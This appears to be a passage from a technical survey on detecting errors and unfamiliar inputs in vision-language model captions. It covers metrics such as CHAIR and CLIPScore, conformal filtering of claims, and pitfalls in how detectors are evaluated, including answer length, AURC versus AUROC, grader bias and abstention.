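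Errors are common in long descriptions. *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found at least one error in 87.8% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of everyday photographs. Newer models do much better. *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in only 6.5% of GPT-5's sentences. Even at that rate, a ten-sentence caption would be error-free only about half the time if errors were independent. Real errors may cluster in difficult images, in which case more captions would be error-free.

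A caption can also mislead by leaving something out. A description of a medicine bottle may be true but omit the dose. No confidence score on the written text can reveal this, because the score only covers what the model wrote. Finding omissions requires a separate list of what the caption should mention. *SC-Captioner* (2025) measures omissions using recall, the share of objects in a reference caption that also appear in the new one. If the reference mentions eight objects and the new caption mentions four of them and nothing else, its precision is 100% but its recall is 50%. A user with a new photograph has no reference caption, so caption detectors deal almost entirely with false statements.

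### What counts as an error

Suppose a model writes "A man in a red jacket rides a black horse", but the jacket is blue. How much of the caption is wrong depends on the unit being scored, such as a word or the whole caption.

| Unit | Result in the example | Usual way to label it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caption | wrong | a person looks for any error, or a program applies a threshold to a measure such as CIDEr |
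| Sentence | wrong | people mark it correct, incorrect or impossible to tell |
| Claim | one of four is wrong | a language model splits the text into simple claims, and a strong model labels each one |
| Object | none is wrong | a program compares the objects in the text with those in the image |
| Word or token | "red" is wrong | people mark the false words |

Smaller units give the user more information but are harder to label. Saito and colleagues focus on sentences partly because people's judgements about which words are wrong are more subjective. Models usually label claims, and they also make mistakes. In *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026), a human reviewer agreed with GPT-5.4's labels on 86.0% of 372 claims.

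The best-known measure for objects is CHAIR, from 2018. It has two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{mentioned objects that are not in the image}}{\text{all mentioned objects}}$$

$$\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with at least one such object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Suppose one caption mentions a dog, a frisbee and a car, but the picture has no car. A second caption correctly mentions a cat and a sofa. One of the five objects mentioned is not in its picture, so CHAIR$_i$ is 20%. One of the two captions mentions an object that is not there, so CHAIR$_s$ is 50%.

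CHAIR would not detect the red jacket error, because it ignores colours, counts and positions. It also requires a list of the objects in the image, so it is mainly a way to grade captions on labelled datasets. *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning* (2026) still uses CHAIR, together with a newer measure of false objects called ALOHa, and notes that no single measure covers every kind of error. For testing detectors, sentences labelled by people and claims labelled by strong models have largely replaced CHAIR.

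### Image-text similarity barely reacts to a false detail

CLIPScore is the obvious candidate for detecting caption errors, since it needs no reference caption and a low score should mean that the caption doesn't fit the image.

One false detail hardly changes the similarity between an image and its caption. Atabuzzaman and colleagues used CLIP to score individual claims made by five generative models and got AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.66. For Phi-3.5-Vision's descriptions of everyday photographs, the average similarity was 0.207 for true claims and 0.203 for false ones. Saito and colleagues got similar results with whole sentences. TripletCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to be more sensitive to how the parts of a sentence fit together, had an average AUROC of 0.52.

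CLIP's training probably explains much of this, because the mismatched captions in each batch usually differ from the right one in nearly everything. A caption with only the jacket colour wrong would still match the image far better than those captions do, and the same would be true in ViLU's caption-matching tests.

CLIPScore isn't a reliable guide to a model's overall error rate either. *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (2024) compared captions from two models with the original texts from the web. The first model's captions had an average CLIPScore of 33.1 and a 17.0% share of false objects, and the second's had 32.6 and 19.7%. The web texts had the lowest average CLIPScore, 31.6, but a smaller share of false objects (18.8%) than the second model's captions.

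Reference captions make errors easier to detect. Sarto and colleagues tested caption measures on FOIL, a dataset that pairs correct captions with copies that have one wrong word, and counted how often the correct caption scored higher. Two learned measures did much worse without reference captions, which a detector won't have for new photographs.

Specialised models may be more useful than general-purpose CLIP. Li and colleagues tested several scores for removing doubtful claims from chest X-ray reports written by the medical model MAIRA-2. At the same level of reliability, they could keep more of the text using BiomedCLIP, a contrastive model trained on biomedical images and text, than using scores based on token probabilities. A small document model also outperformed token probabilities on invoices.

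### Generative models find many false sentences but miss subtle ones

HalDec-Bench is the largest direct test of caption error detectors. Ten models described 2,000 varied photographs, and the benchmark also includes pictures from image generators. People labelled about 104,000 sentences, of which 16,800 contained an error. Saito and colleagues left out sentences that the labellers marked as impossible to judge, such as those that mentioned a smell.

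Each generative detector received an image and one sentence and scored their match from 0 to 100. The table shows the AUROC for separating true from false sentences. Each column shows results for one model that wrote captions, except the last, which shows the average over eight such models.

| Detector | ShareGPT4V | Llama-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
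| TripletCLIP | 0.507 | 0.509 | 0.539 | 0.526 | 0.513 | 0.520 |
| GPT-4o | 0.758 | 0.639 | 0.582 | 0.559 | 0.589 | 0.659 |
| Llama-4 (400B) | 0.811 | 0.647 | 0.719 | 0.651 | 0.530 | 0.721 |
| GPT-5 | 0.854 | 0.784 | 0.723 | 0.698 | 0.604 | 0.779 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.852 | 0.830 | 0.807 | 0.758 | 0.542 | 0.798 |

Better captioning models make fewer errors, but their errors are harder to detect. ShareGPT4V, an older open model, made errors in more than a quarter of its sentences, and GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro detected these errors well. None of the 21 detectors scored above 0.622 on Gemini-3-Pro's captions. Newer detectors may do better, but they will also have to check captions from newer models.

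Benchmarks with artificial errors can hide this difficulty. GPT-5-mini scored 0.946 on FOIL but only 0.697 on GPT-4o's captions in HalDec-Bench.

#### What the detectors miss

Wrong attributes, such as colours and textures, were the most common errors for many captioning models, but detectors had the most trouble with directions and numbers. An earlier version of the paper, *HalDec-Bench* (2025), gives examples such as describing a person as facing left when they face right, or counting three people when there are two. It lists relation errors separately, such as "a man riding a horse" when he is standing next to it. *FarSLIP* (2025) manually checked 200 machine-written captions for satellite and aerial images and found that counting errors were the most common.

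Detectors also gave higher scores to sentences from the beginning of a caption, whether or not those sentences were true. This happened even though the detectors scored each sentence separately, without information about its position. Saito and colleagues suggest that opening sentences tend to be general overviews, which may seem plausible because they are common in training data.

Models are also worse at finding their own errors than those of other models. The 109-billion-parameter version of Llama-4 was a better detector than GPT-4o on average (0.706 against 0.659), but worse on the captions it had written (0.599 against 0.639). It is therefore better to have a different model check a caption, if one of similar quality is available.

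Averaging the scores of two detectors often helps. Combining this version of Llama-4 with GPT-5-mini raised the AUROC on GPT-4o's captions from 0.697, for GPT-5-mini alone, to 0.739. On Gemini-3-Pro's captions, the combination still reached only 0.579.

A detector that finds a false sentence may still be unable to identify which words are false. Saito and colleagues gave four models false sentences, told them that each sentence contained an error, and asked them to find the false words. The best of the four, the larger Llama-4, located only 24.2% of the false passages on average. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro weren't part of this test.

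An imperfect detector can still be useful for cleaning training data, where discarding most of the text is acceptable. The smaller Llama-4 had an AUROC of only 0.678 on GPT-4o's captions, but only 5.0% of the sentences in its top-rated fifth were false. Keeping only that fifth would not work for someone who wants a full description of a photograph.

### Confidence in single claims and words

Token probabilities provide confidence scores for parts of a caption with the least computation. But a false sentence can use very typical language. Saito and colleagues measured the probability Llama-4 assigned to each sentence when they paired it with a random image. False sentences were more probable on average than true ones, and the pattern was similar with the correct image.

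Atabuzzaman and colleagues compared token probabilities with a more direct check. They show the model the image again with one claim from its caption and ask whether the claim is true. The score is the probability of "yes" as a share of the two possible answers:

$$S = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})}$$

If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the score is 0.75. This score is P(True), computed for one claim at a time. The table gives the AUROC for separating true from false claims in descriptions of everyday photographs.

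| Model that wrote and checked the claims | CLIP similarity | Token probability | Yes-or-no check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.631 | 0.611 | 0.819 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.523 | 0.555 | 0.763 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.519 | 0.531 | 0.716 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.512 | 0.579 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.516 | 0.605 | 0.699 |

The yes-or-no check is clearly the best of the three for every model. It was also the best on invoices and on descriptions of birds, cars and dogs, with AUROCs from 0.68 to 0.77. The check performs worst for Qwen3-VL-8B, the newest model, which fits the finding that better models make subtler errors.

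P(True) did poorly on whole answers in several tests. A short claim such as "the jacket is red" may be easier to check, but the tests also used different models and data, which could explain the difference in results. The comparison with token probabilities is also indirect, because Atabuzzaman and colleagues computed them for the claim as worded in the checking prompt, not for the original words of the caption.

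Other detectors assess only the words that name objects. SVAR uses the model's attention to the image, and Contextual Lens uses its internal activations. Park and colleagues point out that such methods can't judge a whole response, and their results on question answering support this. Across four models and four datasets, the two detectors did not reliably identify wrong answers, with AUROC ranging from 0.29 to 0.62 for SVAR and from 0.48 to 0.71 for Contextual Lens.

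### Removing doubtful claims under a guarantee

With a score for each claim, a program can delete the doubtful ones and keep the rest. Li and colleagues' method, ConfLVLM, chooses the threshold so that the remaining text comes with a statistical guarantee. It uses conformal prediction, a general technique for setting thresholds from labelled examples:

1. A generative model describes a few hundred calibration images, and a language model splits each description into claims.
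2. A strong model labels every claim as true or false, and a detector such as CLIP scores it.
3. For each description, the program finds the lowest threshold that removes enough false claims to bring the remaining error within the user's tolerance $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0$, it has to remove all of them.
4. The program sorts these thresholds from lowest to highest and picks one near the top.
5. For a new image, it deletes every claim that doesn't score above the chosen threshold and joins the rest into a caption.

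Suppose a description has three true claims with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and one false claim with a score of 0.6. The lowest threshold that removes the false claim is 0.6, and it also removes the true claim at 0.5.

With 400 calibration images and an allowed failure rate $\alpha$ of 10%, the program picks the 361st lowest threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its own required threshold is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the order. The chosen threshold is therefore high enough with a probability of at least 361/401, or just over 90%. In general,

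$$\Pr(\text{error in the filtered caption} \le \lambda) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

#### What the guarantee assumes

The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that the new case could have been any of the calibration cases. A threshold set on clear photographs from COCO comes with no guarantee for a blind user's blurred photographs. A new version of the captioning model also requires recalibration.

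The guarantee is an average over all images. It could hold for 95% of ordinary photographs and only 60% of unusual ones, as long as the overall rate is at least 90%. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), which filters claims from text-only models, also gives an average guarantee. Li and colleagues note that medical uses may need guarantees for particular groups of patients.

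Omissions don't count as errors, so an empty caption always passes. The guarantee therefore holds with any score, however bad, because the program deletes more text when the detector is poor. Meeting the guarantee is thus no evidence that a detector works, and the better test is how much true text remains.

#### How much text is lost

On LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, with no tolerance for errors and $\alpha$ at 10%, ConfLVLM with CLIP removed 95.3% of the false claims. But only about 34% of the claims it removed were false. Li and colleagues' results from removing claims at random suggest that about a third of all claims were false. At that rate, the filter would remove about 92 of every 100 claims, including 60 true ones. According to Atabuzzaman and colleagues, 57% of the descriptions lost every claim.

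Filtering removes less text when some error is allowed. Li and colleagues count a false object as three points and any other error as one. With a tolerance of three points, the median description by Llama-3.2-11B-Vision had four claims after filtering. Before filtering, three quarters of its descriptions had at least ten.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues' method, IntroConformal, instead guarantees a limit on the average share of false claims in the remaining text, counting empty captions as having none. They aim for 10%, but have to correct for choosing among as many as 20,000 thresholds. With 400 calibration images, this correction weakens the guaranteed limit to 17%, which holds with at least 90% probability. On the test images, the actual share was below 10% for every score they used with this method.

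The table compares two scores under this guarantee, again on everyday photographs.

| Model | Empty captions, token probability | Empty captions, yes-or-no check | Removed claims that were true, token probability | Removed claims that were true, yes-or-no check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 74% | 25% | 64.6% | 58.6% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 64% | 23% | 73.7% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 64% | 13% | 84.6% | 82.0% |
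| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53% | 0% | 86.1% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12% | 0% | 91.4% | 88.4% |

A better score leaves far fewer captions empty. But most of the removed claims are still true, especially for the newer models, which make fewer false claims. Results on other material vary. With the yes-or-no check, 78% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of birds, cars and dogs ended up empty, compared with 8% of Phi-3.5-Vision's.

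Atabuzzaman and colleagues also report fewer empty captions than ConfLVLM in most tests. The comparison probably uses different guarantees for the two methods, because their ConfLVLM results for three models match the ones Li and colleagues published under a stricter guarantee. The gain may come partly from the looser guarantee, not just the better score.

Random mistakes in the calibration labels also lead to more text being removed. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels at random, the share of empty captions for LLaVA-1.5 rose from 25% to 53.5%, and with 15% flipped it rose to 77.1%. The remaining text became more accurate because the extra apparent errors raised the threshold. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because, if the labelling model regularly accepts wrong directions as correct, the threshold may be too low and the guarantee won't cover those errors.

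### Unfamiliar inputs

Most research on OOD detection for generated text deals with text inputs. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested summarisation and translation models. Like captioning, both tasks produce free text from a given input. Their summarisation model was trained on BBC news, and in a typical failure it summarised a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted".

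Perplexity did not reliably detect articles from unfamiliar sources. Its AUROC was 0.424 for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, worse than guessing, but 0.909 for Reddit stories. In translation, its AUROC ranged from 0.343 to 0.657.

Distances between embeddings worked much better. Ren and colleagues averaged the model's internal representations of all the tokens and measured the squared Mahalanobis distance to the training data. They then subtracted the distance to a broad collection of web text:

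$$\text{RMD}(z) = d^2_{\text{training}}(z) - d^2_{\text{background}}(z)$$

The score is the first distance minus the second. Distances of 50 and 80 give −30, which suggests the text is familiar, while distances of 120 and 90 give 30, which suggests it is unfamiliar. When computed on the summaries, the score had an AUROC of 0.958 for the CNN and Daily Mail articles. It failed on legal translations, with an AUROC of 0.355, possibly because their vocabulary overlaps heavily with that of the training data.

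Ren and colleagues found that perplexity was reasonable for deciding which outputs to show when inputs were familiar, but that combining it with the out-of-distribution score worked much better when they were unfamiliar.

In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) improved on these distances by replacing the plain average over tokens, in which unusual tokens can cancel each other out, with a learned weighting. On summarisation, using representations of the input, their method had an average FPR95 of 4.7%, compared with 27.8% for the best competing method. They suggest that perplexity does worse on summaries than on translations because an article has many good summaries, so the model's probabilities are spread out even when the article is familiar. The same applies to captioning, since an image has many good captions.

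#### The one study of captioning

Shalev, Shalev and Keshet (2022), in *A Baseline for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples in Image Captioning*, tested whether a caption's probability can be used to detect unfamiliar images. They trained six captioning models on COCO or Flickr-8K, two collections of everyday photographs, and compared the probabilities of captions for ordinary test photographs with those for eight sets of unfamiliar images. As a baseline, they trained an image classifier on the objects in the same photographs and used its maximum softmax probability (MSP).

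The table gives the AUROC for ORT, one of the two best captioning models, trained on COCO.

| Unfamiliar images | Caption probability | Classifier's MSP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise | 0.985 | 0.899 |
| Cartoon faces | 0.986 | 0.912 |
| Photographs with heavy JPEG compression | 0.931 | 0.822 |
| Photographs with artificial snow | 0.829 | 0.712 |
| Photographs turned into cartoons | 0.836 | 0.852 |
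| Scenes with objects absent from COCO | 0.769 | 0.641 |

Over all eight sets, the six captioning models scored between 0.82 and 0.90, compared with 0.73 for the classifier, so MSP's counterpart for free text did better here than MSP itself. Nouns, verbs and adjectives were less probable for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, while words such as "the" and "in" were about equally probable for both. This supports giving more weight to words that depend on the image.

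However, the score did best on images that hardly anyone would mistake for normal photographs. Unknown objects in natural scenes are a more realistic problem. Shalev and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.77 on these for four of the six captioning models. Detection also depends heavily on how the model picks words. For another model, Top-Down, the AUROC on unknown objects was 0.736 with beam search, which keeps several likely captions and picks the most probable. It fell to 0.555 when the model sampled each word from the ten most likely ones.

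The study measured whether an image was unfamiliar, not whether its caption was wrong. The two were almost the same for heavily compressed photographs, where ORT's CIDEr score fell from 1.28 to 0.08, close to the 0.06 for random words. Rejecting those images therefore lost almost no useful captions. Shalev and colleagues did not measure caption quality for scenes with unknown objects, where a caption could still describe most of the picture correctly.

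Poor images still cause errors in more recent models. In *ClipTTT* (2026), a vision-language model given distorted street photographs described people walking and a busy train station that weren't there. But Shalev and colleagues' test would be hard to repeat with such models, because it relied on knowing which objects were missing from the training data. Hofmann and colleagues identify the same problem for large language models.

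## What can make a detector look better than it is?

A detector can do well in a test without being good at finding errors. Its score may just track the length of the answers, or its results may improve because the model became more accurate. If answers are graded incorrectly, even a useless score can look strong. The tests below cover CLIP and older image classifiers, generative models as recent as 2026's Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and several text-only language models, which supply most of the evidence on grading.

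### Answer length

VLM-UQBench tests how well uncertainty scores separate poor inputs from clean ones. Wang and colleagues included the number of words in the answer as a control. The table gives the AUROC for separating poor photographs from clean ones. The last column shows the best of four scores based on sampled answers, after controlling for answer length.

| Model | Poor photographs refused | Length alone | Semantic entropy | Best score, length controlled |
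| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 12B | 71% | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63% | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 19% | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8% | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Gemma 4 12B refused to answer for 71% of the poor photographs but only 3% of the clean ones. Refusals tend to differ in length from ordinary answers, so counting words can identify most of them. Any score that varies with length has the same advantage. InternVL3.5-8B rarely refuses, and length is useless for that model.

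To control for length, Wang and colleagues computed each AUROC in two ways and kept the lower result. One way compares only clean and poor items whose answers are equally long. The other subtracts from each score the trend with length seen among clean answers. On Gemma 4 12B, adding an uncertainty score to a classifier that already used length raised its AUROC by only 0.01. The 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro is less reliable because it rises to 0.66 if the control uses the full answer instead of the first 20 tokens. For poor questions, however, the best length-controlled AUROC was at least 0.72 on all nine models.

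Controlling for length may remove part of what the score should measure, because a refusal is itself a sign of uncertainty. But users can recognize a refusal by reading it, without a detector.

The problem also depends on the prompt. When Wang and colleagues added "Answer with a short phrase", the share of poor photographs refused by the four models they tested fell from 27–71% to 11–43%. On Gemma 4 12B, length alone no longer beat the best uncertainty score, reaching 0.82 against 0.88. The instruction also lowered the best score for ambiguous image-question pairs by 0.06 to 0.07 on all four models.

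Length can also be a real sign of error. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that wrong answers to text-only questions tend to be longer. For the language model Mistral 7B, the average length of ten sampled answers detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.713, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.635 for perplexity. A detector that does only slightly better than answer length may still work, but its added complexity contributes little.

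### Accuracy mistaken for detection

AURC is the error rate among accepted outputs, averaged over all levels of coverage, so it improves whenever the model makes fewer mistakes. Tip-Adapter uses stored labelled images to change CLIP's predictions, and one variant of TrustVLM uses its prototypes in a similar way. The table shows how much these changes affect AURC, using Dong and colleagues' averages over ten datasets, with AURC multiplied by 1,000 and AUROC by 100.

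| Method | Accuracy | AURC | AURC if the scores were random | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP with MSP | 63.6% | 188.8 | 364 | 82.2 |
| Tip-Adapter with MSP | 72.1% | 120.7 | 279 | 82.9 |
| TrustVLM | 63.6% | 168.1 | 364 | 87.0 |
| TrustVLM, predictions changed | 76.3% | 112.0 | 237 | 84.3 |

The fourth column follows from the definition of AURC. With random scores, the expected error rate among accepted predictions is the model's overall error rate at every level of coverage, so AURC equals that error rate. Switching to Tip-Adapter would therefore lower a random detector's AURC by 84 points, compared with the 68-point drop for MSP. AUROC, which compares right predictions with wrong ones regardless of how many there are of each, hardly changed.

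TrustVLM's variant improves AURC by an average of 56 points but worsens AUROC. (Dong and colleagues report the AURC fall as 56.06%, but that figure is the difference in points, and the relative fall is about a third.) The contrast is largest on satellite images, where accuracy rises from 42.1% to 83.6% and AURC falls from 303.8 to 73.0, but AUROC drops from 85.5 to 74.9. Dong and colleagues suggest that some difficult images now get the right label but keep a low score, which makes them hard to tell from the remaining errors. The variant is a worse detector, but someone choosing a complete system may still prefer it because it makes far fewer mistakes.

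AUROC has the opposite weakness, as Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. A method that changes the classifier also changes which predictions are wrong, and it can raise AUROC by adding errors that are easy to detect. Suppose four correct predictions score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3. The AUROC is 0.875. If the classifier also gets the prediction at 0.4 wrong, every correct prediction scores higher than every wrong one, and AUROC rises to a perfect 1 even though accuracy falls from 67% to 50%. AURC gets worse, going from 0.131 to 0.192.

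ConfidNet, which learns to estimate the probability of the true class, is a similar case. It had a higher AUROC on two small image datasets than a baseline that averages the softmax over 50 runs with parts of the classifier randomly switched off. But training the classifier for that baseline also made the classifier more accurate. Jaeger and colleagues found that the baseline had a slightly better (lower) AURC on CIFAR-10 (5.23 against 5.32) and a larger lead on CIFAR-100 (67.0 against 72.7).

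For this reason, Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC as the main measure, with the same classifier for every detector where possible. Traub, Bungert and colleagues, including Jaeger, later showed in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) that AURC gives too much weight to errors with high confidence. An error at the top of the confidence ranking counts in the error rate at every level of coverage, while one at the bottom counts only when the system accepts everything.

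AURC can get worse when AUROC improves, because AURC gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking. With six predictions ranked from most to least confident, moving an error from second place to first adds 0.167 to AURC, while moving one from last place to fifth adds only 0.033. If two of the six are errors, in second and fourth place, AUROC is 0.375 and AURC is 0.344. Moving those errors to first and last place raises AUROC to 0.5 but worsens AURC to 0.436. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores using a measure that weights errors more evenly, the scores ranked differently than under AURC on five of six datasets.

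### Correctness labels

Free-text answers need a grader, and a detector's measured quality depends on which one the researchers use. Besides exact match and model judges, many studies use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. It combines the share $P$ of the answer's words in that sequence with the share $R$ of the reference's words:

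$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An answer usually counts as right if its $F_1$ passes a threshold such as 0.3. The table applies three automatic graders to invented answers about the colour of a bus, where the reference answer is "red".

| Answer | In fact | Exact match | ROUGE-L, threshold 0.3 | Contains the reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| red | right | right | right (1.00) | right |
| The bus in the photograph is red | right | wrong | wrong (0.25) | right |
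| It is not red | wrong | wrong | right (0.40) | right |

A competent model judge should get all three right. Searching for the reference inside the answer can mark many correct answers wrong when the wording differs. Wang and colleagues found that this method would have given Qwen2.5-VL-7B an accuracy of 12.7% on simple counting questions, while a grader that recognises number words gave 98.7%.

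#### When the grader and the detector share a bias

Grading mistakes make some detectors look better or worse than they are if the mistakes depend on something that also affects the detector's score. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that mistakes unrelated to the score pull AUROC towards 0.5 but don't systematically favour any method.

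A detector can look better than it is when the grader wrongly rejects correct answers that the detector scores low. Suppose a detector uses only length and gives every long answer a low score. Of eight answers, two are short and right, two short and wrong, two long and right, and two long and wrong. The detector is useless, with an AUROC of 0.5. If the grader marks all the long answers wrong, only the two correct short answers still count as right, and the AUROC rises to 0.83 even though the detector hasn't changed.

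ROUGE-L has this bias because every extra word lowers $P$, and sequence probability has it because every extra token lowers the product. In *The Illusion of Progress*, answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the ROUGE-L threshold, whether or not they were right. The table shows what happened when the study replaced ROUGE-L with GPT-4o-mini as the judge of Mistral 7B's answers to questions from Google searches.

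| Detector | AUROC, graded by ROUGE-L | AUROC, graded by the model judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |

Semantic entropy moves from fourth place to first. Effective rank and EigenScore, which measure how varied the model's internal activations are, each fall one place and lose more than 0.20 in AUROC. For Mistral 7B, their correlations with answer length were 0.80 and 0.89. In another test, repeating the sentences of each answer four times raised an AUROC measured with ROUGE-L from 0.852 to 0.964, although this added no information.

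Santilli and colleagues found the same kind of reordering across seven graders, eight uncertainty methods, four datasets and four models. Answer length alone did well when the grader measured word overlap or embedding similarity, but ranked last when the grader was a model judge. In *The Illusion of Progress*, length stayed competitive even with a model judge, so how well length actually predicts errors probably varies with the model and the prompt.

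Santilli and colleagues had four annotators label 450 answers, and model judges agreed best with those labels. But if the same language model grades the answers and forms part of the detector, the grader and the detector may make the same mistakes. A judge that gives higher grades to answers written in a confident style could also make detectors that use a model's stated confidence look better than they are.

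All of this evidence comes from text-only questions. The overlap problem may matter more for captioning, because many recent studies of visual question answering already use model judges. Sarkar and colleagues mark a caption as right or wrong by its CIDEr score, which also compares word sequences, so a detector that favours typical wording could benefit.

### Abstention counted as success

The judge in *The Illusion of Progress* labels refusals as hallucinations. A detector that gives refusals low confidence is therefore scored as having found errors, even though users can see without a detector that "I can't tell" is not an answer.

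Tests that count how often a model correctly declines have a different problem, because they leave out questions the model used to answer correctly but no longer does. Zhang (2026) counted these lost answers in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small 2025 model, on ordinary multiple-choice questions, then added different ways of declining and compared each answer with the one the model had given before. The test set, based on the benchmark by Miyai and colleagues, had 5,626 answerable and 5,052 unanswerable items, all with "none of the above" as an option.

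| Method | Unanswerable items declined | Accuracy on answerable items | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 54.6% | 87.2% | n/a | n/a |
| Training on examples of abstention | 87.5% | 85.3% | 140 | 33 |
| CLIP-UP EmbLoRA | 64.7% | 86.9% | 62 | 41 |
| Probe at its default threshold | 92.2% | 81.9% | 298 | 0 |
| ReFrain, strict | 61.9% | 87.2% | 0 | 0 |
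| ReFrain, looser | 74.1% | 87.1% | 8 | 0 |

The probe is a simple classifier applied to the model's output at the first token of the answer. At its default threshold, it is the best method judged by the second column alone, but it also discards 298 right answers, about 6% of all the model's right answers. ReFrain uses the same probe but chooses a threshold that rejects few or no right answers on a separate set of questions.

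Accuracy can also hide the loss of correct answers. CLIP-UP EmbLoRA trains the model further and gives it signals from CLIP about how well the image and text match. Accuracy falls by only 0.4 points because the model loses 62 correct answers but gains 41. Some of the lost answers were ones that the first round of fine-tuning had corrected. That round corrected 57 answers, of which CLIP-UP EmbLoRA kept 40 and ordinary abstention training kept 23.

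Losses were much smaller on a second set of 912 answerable items about diagrams. Ordinary abstention training lost four right answers and corrected five wrong ones. The looser version of ReFrain lost no right answers, but it declined 4.9 percentage points fewer of the unanswerable items. How many right answers a model loses when it learns to decline evidently depends on the material. The number of separate questions is also smaller than these counts, since many items repeat a question with the options reordered.

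### Truncation, familiar images and missing baselines

VLM-UQBench scores only the first 20 tokens of each answer. For five open models, this limit truncated between 84% and 97% of the answers about photographs from blind users, so the scores cover only the start of those answers and may miss the part that matters.

Errors caused by cut-off answers can also look like failures of perception. Gemini 3.8 Flash used part of its output limit on hidden reasoning, even with that feature switched off. Its visible answer was incomplete for 18% of clean images and for up to 73% of the most heavily pixelated ones. At that level of pixelation, 7% of the incomplete answers were right, compared with 43% of the complete ones. A score that rises with pixelation may therefore seem to track visual mistakes when many of the answers were cut off by the output limit.

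All of VLM-UQBench's photographs from blind users come from the public training split of VizWiz, which current models may have been trained on. If a model has memorized some of the answers, its accuracy and confidence could both be different on new photographs. It is hard to say which detectors memorization would help.

Each set in the benchmark has at most 150 items, so small differences in AUROC may be noise. The sampling procedure adds more variation. When Wang and colleagues reran Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a different sampling setup, AUROC changed by at most 0.04 for semantic entropy but by up to 0.17 for other scores based on sampled answers. A lead of two or three points in a single run is therefore weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

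Detectors are even harder to compare on closed models. Because Gemini doesn't expose its token probabilities, a new detector tested on it can't be compared with MSP, which is often one of the strongest simple baselines. VLM-UQBench also computes semantic entropy from token probabilities on open models but from the share of samples in each group of answers with the same meaning on Gemini, so the two scores aren't quite the same.

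Rounding can also lower MSP's score. When a classifier is very confident, the computer may round many different probabilities to 1, so they can no longer be ranked. Jaeger and colleagues measured an AUROC of 94.9 for MSP on CIFAR-10 with 64-bit numbers, 85.9 with the usual 32-bit numbers and 69.3 with 16-bit numbers. A new method could therefore beat 32-bit MSP by several points and still be worse than 64-bit MSP.

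### The case for one common task

Jaeger and colleagues argue that many of these problems persist because researchers have split one task into several. Misclassification detection, OOD detection, selective classification and uncertainty estimation are all meant to keep a classifier's errors from going unnoticed. Yet each field has its own measures and baselines, and researchers often don't compare methods that serve the same purpose.

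Jaeger and colleagues mainly object that tests of OOD detection measure how well a detector spots outliers rather than how well it spots the classifier's errors. A detector's score rises when it accepts a familiar image that the classifier mislabels, and falls when it accepts an unusual image that the classifier labels correctly. It is also unclear how unusual an image must be to count as an outlier. They therefore want to test every detector on how well it identifies wrong predictions, using ordinary images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes and entirely new classes.

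When they ran such a comparison on image classifiers, no newer method beat MSP across the whole range. The OOD methods did best mainly on images of very different classes. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis distance had a better AURC than MSP on new classes from CIFAR-10 (219 against 238, where lower is better). On new varieties of known classes, its AURC was more than twice as high as MSP's (158 against 70). These classifiers were neither contrastive nor generative, but Dong and colleagues later found the same advantage for MSP in detecting CLIP's wrong labels.

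The argument is stronger for models that generate free text, because they can answer correctly about an unfamiliar image. By this standard, neither Shi and Lee's test of unfamiliar image-question pairs nor VLM-UQBench's test of poor photographs measures error detection.

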